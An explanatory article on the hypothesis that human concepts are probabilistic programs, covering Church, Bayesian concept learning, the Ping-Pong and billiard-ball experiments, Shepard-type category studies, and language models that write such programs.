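# Concepts as probabilistic programs: the evidence from human concept learning, and whether human values are represented the same way

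## What does it mean to say that a concept is a probabilistic program?

A concept is a reusable unit of thought, such as DOG, STRENGTH or GRANDMOTHER. People use concepts to sort things into kinds, predict what they will do, and build larger thoughts. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how the mind represents concepts. According to the probabilistic language of thought hypothesis, a concept is a small program that makes random choices as it runs, and people build complicated concepts out of simpler ones, much as programmers build software.

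If concepts are probabilistic programs, desires, goals and moral rules might have the same form. But a person represents things in the world, represents what other people want, and has desires of their own, and the mind could use a different format for each. Good evidence that the concept DOG is a program would therefore not show that the desire for a dog is also a program.

Any theory of concepts has to account for two properties, which Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg call productivity and gradedness in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (2015). Productivity means that people can combine concepts without any obvious limit. For example, everyone understands the question of how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations each year, though hardly anyone has considered it before (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Gradedness means that judgements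 that use concepts come in degrees. Someone who hears barking behind a door is fairly sure there is a dog, and would be less sure if the sound were fainter. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg argue that each of the older theories handles one of these properties well at the expense of the other.

### Older theories of concepts

The classical theory treats a concept as a definition. BACHELOR, for example, consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and applies to whatever satisfies both. Definitions combine easily, since you can always add another condition. But they don't explain why people find apples more typical fruit than plums and classify apples as fruit more quickly. Philosophers have also produced hardly any definitions that their colleagues accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005).

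Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, replaces the definition with a set of features that members typically have. A penguin has enough of these features to count as a bird but too few to be a good example, so the theory explains why some members seem more typical than others. It has trouble explaining how concepts combine. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although neither pets nor fish typically are, and there is no typical chair that someone bought on a Wednesday.

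According to exemplar theory, people remember individual examples of a concept, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, rather than a summary. They judge a new object by its similarity to those examples. This also makes membership a matter of degree, but people have no remembered examples to use when they meet a new combination of concepts.

On another view, called "theory theory", a concept gets its content from its place in an intuitive theory, as "force" does from its place in physics. This explains why even children judge that a dog remains a dog after surgeons have made it look like a raccoon. Goodman and colleagues group theory theory with definitions as a view that mainly explains how concepts combine into larger thoughts. It has traditionally explained less about degrees of belief.

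According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists increasingly accept that people use prototypes, examples and theories, sometimes all three for the same subject on different occasions. The entry uses "concept" for a mental symbol, such as the one that stands for dogs, and "conception" for the information stored about dogs. The program hypothesis covers both, since it supposes a symbol and a function attached to it. Some of the disagreement about whether concepts "are" programs arises because writers differ on whether "concept" means the symbol or the information.

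### Fodor's language of thought

The idea that thought has a grammar long predates the computer, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor argued that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner language, often called Mentalese, which is closer to the notation of formal logic or machine code than to a natural language like English. Its central property is compositionality, meaning that the meaning of a mental sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

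The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives two arguments for such a language. The first is that anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite set of symbols would explain this if the rules for combining them could be applied again to their own results. A sceptic can reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so the unlimited capacity may be an idealisation that needs no explaining. The second argument, from systematicity, doesn't assume an unlimited capacity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the simplest explanation is that both thoughts contain the same three parts in a different order. Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether a neural network could produce the same regularity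 without mental sentences. Defenders today tend to treat the mental language as a working hypothesis, and many defenders, including Fodor, have granted that people also think in images, maps and other formats.

Fodor's language had no natural place for degrees, because a sentence of logic is either true or false in a given situation. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* (2024), Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum keep the grammar but change what the sentences express, so that a thought makes some states of the world more probable than others. They also depart from Fodor's later view that a concept such as DOG has no inner structure, since a program does have inner structure.

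### Programs that make random choices

A program is a series of instructions that a machine can carry out. Programmers usually divide it into functions, each of which takes an input and returns an output. For example, a function called `double` always returns 4 when given 2. A probabilistic program also includes at least one instruction whose result is random.

Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka and others published a programming language of this kind in 2008, called Church after the logician Alonzo Church. Its basic random function, `flip`, simulates a coin toss. Each call to `(flip 0.7)` is a new toss that has a 70 percent chance of returning "true" and otherwise returns "false". Without a number, `(flip)` simulates a fair coin.

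Random functions combine in the same way as ordinary ones. The expression `(and (flip 0.5) (flip 0.5))` returns true only when both flips do, which happens a quarter of the time. That probability follows from how the flips are combined, so the programmer doesn't have to specify it. A random function can also call itself. For example, a function might flip a fair coin, return 0 if the coin comes up false, and otherwise run itself again and add 1 to the result. It will return 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time, and so on, so one line of code assigns a probability to every whole number.

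Beneath Church lies a smaller mathematical system, the stochastic lambda calculus ("stochastic" means involving chance). It has variables and three ways of making longer expressions: turn an expression into a function, apply a function to an input, or let a fair coin choose between two expressions. The probability that an expression M ends in the result N is

P(M ends in N) = Σ 2^(−C(r))

where the sum runs over every finite sequence of steps r that leads from M to N, and C(r) is the number of coin flips in that sequence. A route with two flips contributes a quarter, a route with three contributes an eighth, and the total over all routes is the probability of the result.

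A concept needs more than coins, of course. Goodman and colleagues illustrate the step with a function for the colour of a person's eyes:

```
(define eyecolor
  (lambda (x) (if (flip) 'blue 'brown)))
```

The word `lambda` defines a function, and `x` is its input, which can be any person. If the coin comes up true, the function returns "blue", and otherwise it returns "brown". We don't have to list in advance the people it might apply to, so it works for Bob and for someone Bob will meet next week.

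As written, the function flips a new coin each time it is called for the colour of Bob's eyes, so two calls will disagree half the time. But Bob's eyes do not change between calls. The coin represents the thinker's uncertainty about Bob, and once the thinker has supposed that his eyes are blue, they must stay blue for the rest of that line of thought. Church handles this with an operator called `mem`. A function wrapped in `mem` makes its random choice once for each input, stores the answer, and returns it whenever it gets that input again. Bob's eye colour therefore stays the same, and Jim's is chosen separately.

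The same issue arises in a simple form in the bare calculus. Suppose a function checks whether its input equals itself, and the input is a coin flip. If the machine flips the coin and then copies the result to both sides of the comparison, the answer is always "true". If it copies the instruction to flip first, it flips twice, and the answer is "false" whenever the results differ. The designers adopted the convention that the input receives its value before the function uses it.

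Stored answers matter more once functions refer to one another. In a richer version of the example, a person's eye colour is random one time in ten. The rest of the time, a fair coin decides whether it copies the father's or the mother's. The program finds the parent's colour by applying the same function to the parent. This is a sketch of what somebody might believe, and Goodman and colleagues admit that it is false as genetics. No rule in the program says that siblings resemble each other, but with storage, a brother and sister whose parents are unrelated have matching eyes just over 70 percent of the time, because both may copy the same parent. Without storage, the program would generate a new eye colour for the mother each time it referred to her, and the children would match only half the time, as strangers do.

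### The hypothesis, stated twice

Goodman and colleagues propose that concepts "have a language-like compositionality and encode probabilistic knowledge", and that this is why people can extend them to new situations and reason with them under uncertainty. They state the hypothesis formally as "Concepts are stochastic functions."

In the example, the concept EYE COLOUR would be the function `eyecolor`, and it would be related to MOTHER and FATHER by using their functions. Someone who learns that Bob has blue eyes should also think it more likely that his mother has them, even though the program runs from mother to son. Reasoning backwards from a result to its probable causes is probabilistic inference, and the proponents count such inferential links as part of a concept's meaning, alongside its definition. Their 2024 restatement gives these links more weight. Its informal version describes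 concepts as holding knowledge through their roles in a larger system for modelling the world, which brings it close to the theory theory. Its formal version adds that the functions belong to a universal programming language, one that can express anything a computer can compute.

The hypothesis allows a concept to start out incomplete. A child who hears the word "aardvark" can create a symbol linked to nothing except perhaps the fact that it is some sort of animal, and fill in the function later. At that stage the concept is close to an unstructured label, so this is a partial concession to Fodor.

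The hypothesis describes what people know and which conclusions that knowledge supports, but leaves open the mental steps by which they reach those conclusions. Two people might share the function for eye colour, but one might answer a question by imagining a few families while the other uses a cruder shortcut. Neither version of the hypothesis describes how neurons could hold or run a stochastic function. Goodman and colleagues see a lead in how Church works, which is by storing results and running many random simulations. They find this somewhat similar to how many neuroscientists think about computation in the brain, but leave the idea for future work. For now, researchers can use reaction times and brain scans to test the hypothesis only if they make further assumptions about how the mind carries out the computation.

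The scope of the hypothesis is less settled than its bold wording suggests. The 2024 chapter offers the framework for modelling all human concepts. But *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016), which shares two authors with that chapter, explicitly does not claim that most human concepts are logical rules, and suggests that categories of natural things may need a different treatment. These positions are compatible because a probabilistic program need not be a rule. For example, one could write a prototype as a program that generates birds, most of which fly. But if prototypes are programs too, it is hard to see what the hypothesis rules out.

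### What could count as evidence

Goodman and colleagues state a theorem that the stochastic lambda calculus can represent every computable probability distribution, meaning every distribution whose probabilities a machine can calculate to any number of digits. They prove a simple case. Suppose a program can flip only fair coins and must return "true" with probability one third. In binary, one third is 0.010101…, with a 1 in every second place. The program flips a coin for each binary digit of a random number and stops at the first digit that differs from the corresponding digit of one third. If the random digit is 0 where one third has a 1, the random number is smaller than one third and the program returns "true"; otherwise it returns "false". It can return "true" only at even-numbered flips, with probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, which add up to one third.

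From the theorem they go on to a broader thesis, that the calculus can express any computable probabilistic model under any reasonable meaning of the phrase. This helps people who build models, because they can use one notation for work that used to need many incompatible ones. But it provides no evidence about the mind, because prototype models, exemplar models and neural networks can all run on a computer and so can all be written in Church. When a psychologist writes a Church program and its output matches people's judgements, the match supports that program over others that predict something different, but not the general claim that concepts are programs, since a successful rival could also have been written as a program.

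What experiments can test is more specific: which primitives people have, in other words which basic operations the mental language supplies ready-made. Logic provides a clean illustration. The single operation NAND ("not both") is enough to build everything that "and", "or" and "not" can build. "A or B", for instance, becomes

(NAND (NAND A A) (NAND B B))

A mind with only NAND could therefore represent the same concepts as a mind with AND, OR and NOT. The two would differ in which concepts have short programs, and people tend to learn a concept more easily when its description is short.

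Piantadosi and colleagues use this difference as a test. In a language with "and", "or" and "not", "red or square" needs one operation, while "red or square but not both" (exclusive "or", or XOR) needs five, because it has to be written as "(red and not square) or (not red and square)". If the language also has XOR as a primitive, each needs one operation, and people should find them equally easy. The researchers taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people, who had to work out what an invented word meant from labelled sets of shapes. "Circle or blue" was in the third of concepts with the highest accuracy, and "circle or blue but not both" was in the middle third. Raw accuracy is a rough guide, since guessing succeeds more often for some concepts than for others, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if XOR is not a primitive.

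The choice of primitives can decide which of two concepts in these experiments is simpler. The length of the shortest program is close to an objective measure of simplicity, because switching from one universal language to another changes it by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. That amount hardly matters for very long programs, but the concepts in these experiments take only a handful of symbols, far fewer than a translator would.

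Nobody has a full list of the primitives. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026), a survey that dates from 2022, treats it as unresolved which concepts are built into the language and which people have to learn. Experiments on adults cannot settle this alone, because an operation that an adult uses as a primitive may be one they constructed in childhood.

Once learners have a concept, they can use it to build others. GRANDMOTHER is the mother of a parent, and a child who has stored that concept as a single unit can reach GREAT-GRANDMOTHER in one more step. Storing a concept doesn't expand what the language can express, but it makes some thoughts much shorter, so a concept that was out of reach may become easy. If people store and reuse concepts in this way, the order in which they learn things should affect what they find simple afterwards, and a teacher or an experimenter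 can vary that order. Goodman and colleagues suggest that this process may drive much of children's long-term development.

### Words for wanting

Applying these ideas to what people want requires distinguishing five terms. Suppose Maria could drive to her father's house on Saturday but takes the slower train. Her *preference* ranks the train above the car, and she may state it, show it in her choice, or keep it to herself. Her *goal* is to be there for lunch, an outcome she has in mind and tries to bring about; in the programs of Goodman and colleagues, a goal is a test that returns "true" or "false" for a state of the world. A *value* is something she cares about lastingly, such as her family, and it shapes many goals and preferences, as well as her habit of phoning her father every Wednesday. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes,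 perhaps 10 for arriving by train, 7 for arriving by car and 0 for staying at home. A *reward function* scores states or courses of action, and a researcher who uses one models Maria as trying to maximise the total. It might subtract 2 points for each minute of driving and 1 for each minute on the train, and add 200 on arrival, so that a ninety-minute train ride scores 110 and an hour's drive scores 80. An economist could fit either function to a record of Maria's trips, but the fit would not show that she has any such numbers in her head.

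## How would a mind reason with such programs and learn new ones?

Inferring the eye color of Bob's mother from his blue eyes is an example of what statisticians call conditioning. It means ruling out every possibility that conflicts with the evidence and seeing how the probability is spread over the rest. According to the probabilistic language of thought hypothesis, people reason by conditioning over possible states of the world and learn concepts by conditioning over possible programs.

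### Guess and check

The simplest way to condition a program on evidence is to run it many times and keep only the runs that agree with the evidence. Suppose we know that Bob has blue eyes and that his parents are unrelated, and we run the eye-colour program 1,000 times. Bob gets blue eyes in about 500 runs. His mother also has blue eyes in about 362 of those, so the probability that she does rises from 0.5 to about 0.72. It rises no further because the program copies Bob's eye colour from his mother only 45 percent of the time.

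Goodman and colleagues write this procedure as a short Church function that keeps calling itself until a run passes the test, so Church needs no special mechanism for inference. A programmer writes a `query` with three parts: the definitions, the question and the evidence. The definitions correspond to a person's concepts, and they persist as the question and the evidence change from one moment to the next. People like Bob appear only in the question and the evidence.

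Guess and check eventually gives the right answer, but it can be very slow. If the evidence had a one in a million chance of arising, we would need about a million runs for each one we kept. Programmers have faster methods that approximate the same answers.

### The Ping-Pong experiments

In 2012, Tobias Gerstenberg and Noah Goodman tested whether people reason about imaginary Ping-Pong tournaments as a conditioned program would. Their program has four definitions. Two of them involve chance:

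```
(define strength
  (mem (lambda (person) (gaussian 10 3))))

(define lazy
  (mem (lambda (person game) (flip 0.1))))
```

The function `strength` draws a number for each player from a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of players fall between 7 and 13. The scale is arbitrary. `mem` keeps each player's strength the same throughout the tournament. The function `lazy` gives a player a 10 percent chance of being lazy in a given game.

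The other two definitions add no randomness. One computes a team's strength by adding up the strengths of its members, after halving the strength of anyone who is lazy in that game. The other makes the stronger team the winner. In a one-on-one game, a weaker player can therefore win only if the stronger one is lazy.

These definitions cover any number of players in teams of any size. With no evidence, the program's average estimate of Bob's strength is 10. If Bob and Mary beat Sue and Bill, the estimate rises to about 11, and if Bob and two teammates beat a team of six, it rises to about 13. The evidence can also be more complicated, such as that Bob's team won and Jane is more than twice as strong as Mary. The programmer rewrites only the evidence in each case. A Bayesian network, an older kind of probabilistic model drawn as a diagram of variables and arrows, would need a separate variable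 for each player's strength in advance.

Goodman and colleagues report that 30 people recruited online saw 20 tournaments of three games each and rated the strength of player A on a slider from "very weak" to "very strong". Eight of the tournaments were one-on-one. Four of these followed the patterns below, and the other four reversed all the results.

| Pattern | Results |
|---|---|
| Confounded | A beats B three times |
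| Strong indirect evidence | A beats B, and B beats C and D |
| Weak indirect evidence | A beats B, and B loses to C and D |
| Diverse | A beats B, C and D |

The indirect patterns are the most interesting, because A plays only once in each. Beating B is stronger evidence of A's ability if B goes on to beat everyone else. The 12 tournaments between pairs were more complicated. In some, A always had the same partner, who might deserve the credit, or kept facing the same opponent. In others, A's partner went on to win or lose without A, or A won with a different partner each time.

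The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with people's average ratings. Averages can hide large differences between people, so the researchers also compared the program with each participant separately and found a median correlation of 0.92. Because they first put the ratings and predictions on a common scale, the correlations show that the program captured which results people found more impressive and the relative sizes of those differences, rather than the positions people chose on the slider.

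Another experiment, with 20 people, added a commentator who always told the truth. Participants rated player A's strength after seeing the results of a one-on-one tournament, then rated A again after the commentator revealed that someone had been lazy in a particular game. For example, if A beats B, who then beats C and D, A looks strong, but the win is less impressive if B was lazy against A. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with average ratings and a median correlation of 0.86 with individuals' ratings. The model kept the same concept definitions, with only a line such as `(lazy 'B 1)` added to the evidence. This makes the experiment a fairly demanding test of the claim that people recombine the same concepts to handle new kinds of information.

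However, the researchers had told participants some of the model's assumptions, including that each player's strength stays fixed and that everyone has a 10 percent chance of playing below their best. So the experiments show that people given these assumptions combine evidence much as the program does, but not that people would make the assumptions by themselves. Other kinds of model might also combine the evidence in the same way. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 chapter that human and model answers start to differ on some other questions.

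### Judging what caused what

Each run of a probabilistic program is a simulation that can be altered, and Goodman and colleagues use this to model judgements about causes. Suppose billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. Their program contains approximate laws of motion, with some random noise after each collision. To judge whether A caused B to go through, the program first estimates anything unseen from what actually happened. It then removes A just before the collision and reruns the scene many times. The more often B misses the gate without A, the more A counts as the cause.

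Gerstenberg and colleagues tested this with pairs of clips in which the balls move identically. In one pair, a brick stands in slightly different places. People judged that A caused B to go through the gate when B would have bounced off the brick if A had not intervened, but they were much less inclined to say so when B would have gone through anyway. In another pair, people judged that A had prevented B from going through only when a teleporter was switched on and would have carried B to the gate if A had not intervened.

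The balls moved the same way within each pair, so an account based only on those movements cannot explain the difference. The clips are good evidence that people imagine what would have happened otherwise, but weaker evidence about the form of the knowledge they use to do so, because the predictions depend on the physics and the noise, which another kind of simulator could also supply.

### Learning a concept by guessing programs

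So far the concepts have been fixed and the learner has been uncertain about the world. To learn a new concept, a person has to be uncertain about the program that represents it. Goodman and colleagues model this with a program that generates other programs at random, following a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions.

A toy grammar for concepts about whole numbers has four equally likely basic tests: "even", "square", "power of two" and "greater than 10". A concept is a single test with probability 0.6, two smaller concepts joined by "and" with probability 0.2, or two joined by "or" with probability 0.2. The smaller concepts are built in the same way. The probability of getting "even" in one step is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. The probability of getting "even and greater than 10" is 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0045, which is about 33 times lower. Every extra part multiplies the probability by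 a number below one, so long programs are improbable. This simplicity prior comes from the way the programs are built, without a separate rule that favours short ones.

The learner can now guess and check again. They draw a program from the grammar, run it to produce some examples, and keep the program if its examples match the ones they have observed. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

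P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(data | h′)

Here h is a hypothesis (a candidate program), and the sum runs over all candidates h′. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(data | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(h | data), is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data.

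Suppose a teacher is thinking of a concept that covers some of the numbers from 1 to 16. She draws three members at random, allowing repeats, and gets 2, 8 and 16. To keep the arithmetic short, the learner considers only three hypotheses, with the priors in the table. The fifth column shows what happens if the learner makes a million guesses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Members | Chance of producing 2, 8, 16 | Surviving guesses | Posterior |
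|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.5 | 16 | 1/4,096 | 122 | 0.053 |
| Even | 0.3 | 8 | 1/512 | 586 | 0.254 |
| Power of two | 0.2 | 5 | 1/125 | 1,600 | 0.693 |

"Power of two" starts as the least probable hypothesis and ends as the most probable. All three hypotheses allow 2, 8 and 16, but "power of two" allows the fewest other numbers. When examples are drawn at random from a concept, a narrower hypothesis that fits them gains support over a wider one, and its advantage grows with each example. Psychologists call this the size principle. After the number 2 alone, "power of two" has a posterior of 0.37, barely ahead of "even" at 0.34. By the third example, getting only powers of two would be a noticeable coincidence if the concept were "even", since only one in eight sets of three random even numbers from this range consists entirely of powers of two.

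The size principle depends on how the examples are chosen. If the learner had picked 2, 8 and 16 and the teacher had answered "yes" to each, all three hypotheses would have predicted those answers equally well. The posteriors would then equal the priors, so the learner would still consider "any number" the best guess.

To judge whether a new number belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that include it. The number 4 is certain to belong, because all three hypotheses include it. The number 6 is even but not a power of two, so its probability is 0.254 + 0.053, or about 0.31. Only "any number" includes 7, so its probability is about 0.05. Each rule gives a yes-or-no answer, but the learner's judgements come in degrees because the learner is unsure which rule is right.

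This removes one obstacle to thinking of concepts as rules, but it doesn't explain every kind of gradedness. People who are certain that apples and plums are both fruit still find apples more typical, so a theory of rules has to explain typicality by something other than uncertainty about membership.

### Searching by small changes

A realistic grammar generates infinitely many programs, so no learner can list them all. Guess and check doesn't help much either, since even with three simple hypotheses, only about one guess in 430 passed the check.

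One alternative is to start with any program and keep making random edits to it. The learner picks a part of the current program, such as one side of an "and", and replaces it with something new from the grammar. They then multiply the prior by the likelihood for both the old and the new version. If the new version scores higher, they adopt it. If it scores lower, they sometimes adopt it anyway, with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. (The rule needs a correction when an edit is easier to make in one direction than the other.)

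In the number example, a learner who holds "even" and thinks of "power of two" will always switch, because the score rises from about 0.0006 to 0.0016, while one who holds "power of two" and thinks of "even" will switch 37 percent of the time. Sometimes accepting a worse program is useful because the learner may have to go through it to reach a better one. If the search goes on long enough, the share of time it spends on each program approaches that program's posterior probability, so it would spend about 69 percent of its time on "power of two". This is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that is available in probabilistic programming languages.

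Someone who searches only briefly may get stuck near their starting point, so the order of the examples could affect what they learn. Order would not affect an exact Bayesian calculation, because multiplying the likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues that found order effects in people. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and kept to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came near the end instead, people settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception. This is evidence against the idea that people calculate exact posteriors, but it is what we would expect if they hold a few hypotheses and revise them as they go.

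### New building blocks, and Fodor's objection

The toy grammar shows how much a stored concept can help with later learning. Suppose someone learns the word "flurb" for even numbers greater than 10 and adds it to the grammar as a fifth basic test. The probability of generating this concept is now 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.12, up from 0.0045. "Square or flurb" becomes about 21 times as probable as it was when the learner had to build "flurb" from the original tests. But the four original tests become slightly less probable, each falling from 0.15 to 0.12, so a learner who stored everything would make every concept harder to find.

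Goodman and colleagues cite DreamCoder, an AI system from 2021, to show how a library can grow. DreamCoder stores whole programs that have worked, and it also looks for pieces that several of them share and turns these into new functions. This lets it learn many more concepts with the same amount of computation. LAPS, a later system based on DreamCoder, also learns from ordinary-language descriptions of the programs.

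Jerry Fodor argued that if learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it, the learner must already be able to think the hypothesis. Someone who guesses that "flurb" means "even and greater than 10" already has the concepts EVEN, GREATER and TEN, and can already combine them. Experience may teach them that the word goes with a thought they could already have. Fodor concluded that people cannot learn primitive concepts, which have no parts. He also came to believe that most everyday concepts, such as DOG, are primitive, which committed him to saying that people don't learn those either.

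Part of the argument holds on the program account, since storing a concept adds nothing to what the mental language can express. But if the grammar would produce a concept only once in ten thousand tries, the concept is expressible only in principle. People can't think with it until they find it, and finding it isn't trivial.

Whether this reply works depends on the primitives. If a few operations are enough to build DOG, then a child needs to be born with only those few, and Fodor's conclusion is much less startling than it sounds. But the reply requires DOG to have parts, which Fodor denied. Some concepts do seem to need primitives of their own. For example, no combination of "and", "if" and coin flips will produce the look of red, so some of a mental language's primitives must come from the senses.

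### Language models as a source of programs

The researchers in the Ping-Pong studies wrote the program by hand, so the studies leave open how a person would come up with it. Researchers can now use language models, which are trained to predict text and can also write code, to write such programs automatically.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program. In the paper's examples, a language model called Codex translates sentences into Church, a probabilistic programming language, which is then used for inference. In a story about a tug-of-war tournament, "Josh won against Lio" is translated into evidence, and "Who is stronger: Gabe or Josh?" into a query. Sentences can also be translated into new definitions. The examples were meant to illustrate the proposal, not to test it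 against human judgements.

Wong, Collins and colleagues carried out such a test in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025). They gave the language model Llama 3.1 short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. For each story, the model translated the observations and questions into code, wrote relevant background knowledge in English, and listed which factors depended on which. It then wrote a complete program, which a standard inference algorithm ran. The model had some help, because its instructions included example programs for the other two sports.

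The researchers ran three experiments. In one, 78 people read stories that explained how factors such as strength and effort affected the results. In another, 80 people read stories that named the factors but left readers to work out how they were related. In the last, 20 people made up extra commentary, for instance that a player had just had an energy drink, and another 20 judged the stories with these additions. One of the synthesised programs represented the energy drink by multiplying the player's pulling strength by 1.3.

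In all three experiments, the programs generally matched people's judgements about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. This partly answers the worry about the Ping-Pong studies, because people reasoned in a similar way even when nobody had told them how the factors were related. The programs also usually matched people more closely than the same language model did when it answered the questions directly or reasoned in words first. The gap was largest for the stories with made-up commentary, where the language model alone tended to give too much weight to a single surprising result, but for the biathlon it did about as well without a program. The human data were noisy, and the comparison didn't include the leading reasoning models of the time, which the researchers expected to do better.

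Language models can also propose programs for a learner to test. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model suggests programs that might explain a set of examples, and the researchers keep the one that makes the fewest errors on held-out examples. Only one of the suggestions has to be good. This method reached 100 percent accuracy from 200 examples, while neural networks trained in the usual way fell close to chance as the inputs grew longer.

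Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use the language model itself as the prior, so each program's prior probability is the one the model assigns it. Their learner picks the input expected to best distinguish the candidate programs, asks for the correct output, and discards every candidate that got it wrong. On a benchmark of 1,114 functions, this improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over letting the language model choose its own questions, although one of the six models tested did worse. All six were overconfident, and the behaviour a model initially favoured was correct far less often than its probabilities implied. A learner with such a prior can settle on a wrong program too soon. Probabilistic programs have also been used to train language models. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language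 Models* (2026), models trained on posteriors computed by such programs gave answers closer to those posteriors.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues apply the approach to human learners. In their model, a hypothesis is a short description in English together with a version in Python code. The prior favours descriptions with fewer words, and the likelihood depends on whether the code fits the examples. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 proposes hypotheses and revises them as each new example arrives. The researchers compared their model with data from people who had tried to learn 250 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. With only five proposals at a time, their model predicted which rules people would find difficult far better than a specialised system that searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example.

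The model also reproduced the order effects in the experiment with 30, 31 and 33. The effects were stronger in people when they had to memorise other numbers at the same time, and stronger in the model when it could keep fewer hypotheses. In Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule, extra computation eventually made the model less like people. These results fit the idea that people consider only a few hypotheses but choose them well.

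GPT-4 can find a good hypothesis in five attempts because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Children manage with far less, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues leave open how people develop this ability without such data. They also leave open whether hypotheses of this kind suit concepts that are hard to define, such as CHAIR. They note that their model cannot learn anything that its language model doesn't already understand, so Fodor's objection has some force against it.

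## Do people learn rules and number concepts as the theory predicts?

If people build concepts from a few basic operations and prefer short programs, they should find concepts with shorter programs easier to learn. Psychologists began testing a version of this prediction decades before anyone described concepts as programs. The early experiments measured only which categories people find hard. Later experiments also compared theories by how well they predict people's mistakes and how the order of lessons changes what people learn.

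### Six types of category

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins introduced the standard test in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961). It uses eight objects that are square or round, black or white, and large or small, four of which belong to a category. There are 70 ways to choose the four, but only six types if we treat the features as interchangeable, along with the two values of each feature. The table gives an example of each type and the number of times features appear in its shortest formula.

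| Type | Example of a category | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| I | Square | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white circles | 4 |
| III | Black squares and large circles | 4 |
| IV | At least two of: square, black, large | 5 |
| V | All squares except the small white one, plus the small white circle | 6 |
| VI | An odd number of: square, black, large | 10 |

People learned type I most easily and type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and type VI was the hardest.

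Jacob Feldman argued in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000) that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest logical formula, and found that this held across a much larger family of concepts. His method for shortening formulas gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for the six types, which matches the human order. However, the method sometimes missed the shortest formula. As the table shows, the shortest formulas for types II and III both have length 4, although people learn type II more easily.

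Formula length also doesn't explain some differences in difficulty. Piantadosi and colleagues found that people learn "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue", and "blue or green" more easily than "circle or blue", though each rule needs just one operation. The first difference may be partly because fewer objects are both circular and blue than are either one, so each positive example of "circle and blue" can tell the learner more. A theory therefore has to describe how people learn from examples, as well as how long the formulas are, to predict difficulty.

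### Rules with uncertainty

Noah Goodman, Feldman and colleagues built such a learner in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning* (2008). Their Rational Rules model generates logical rules from a grammar and weighs them by Bayes' rule. Its prior favours short rules and rules that reuse features. This gives type II an advantage over type III, because a type II rule uses two features twice each, while a type III rule uses all three.

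The model also assumes that any example may be mislabeled. A rule that gets one example wrong becomes less probable but remains possible, so the learner can keep a simple rule that has an exception.

This helps explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. In a well-known 1978 experiment by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, people learned to sort nine objects with four features into five As and four Bs. No single feature separates the two groups, but two of the features each sort seven of the nine objects correctly. People were later very confident that a new object with all the most common A features was an A, more confident than they were about some of the As they had studied. The Rational Rules model gives the same result because the new object satisfies both of the simple but imperfect rules based on those two features, while two of the original As each break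 one.

Prototype and exemplar theories can also explain judgements like these, so the result isn't evidence for rules over similarity. But it does counter the objection that a rule-based theory can't explain why some examples seem better than others.

### Which basic operations do people use?

The basic operations in Rational Rules were chosen in advance. Piantadosi and colleagues tried to infer them from behaviour, using the experiment described earlier, with 108 concepts and 1,596 people. They told participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language, and that whether an object was wudsy might depend on the objects around it. Each person saw 25 sets of one to five shapes. For each set, they said which objects were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. The concepts ranged from "blue" to "same shape as exactly one other blue object". Overall accuracy was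 78 percent, compared with 56 percent for guessing.

Because people answered after every set, a theory had to predict which objects they would get wrong at each point. The researchers combined each candidate mental language with the same learner. They fitted each resulting model's settings to people's answers for one series of examples per concept, then tested its predictions on a second series. The table shows some of the results for concepts that need only simple logic. The last column shows how far each model fell short of the best one in log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model made people's answers.

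| What the learner could use | Variation in answers explained | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "if … then", "if and only if" | 88% | 0 |
| "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | 88% | 8 |
| "And", "or", "not" | 87% | 130 |
| Only NAND ("not both") | 84% | 519 |
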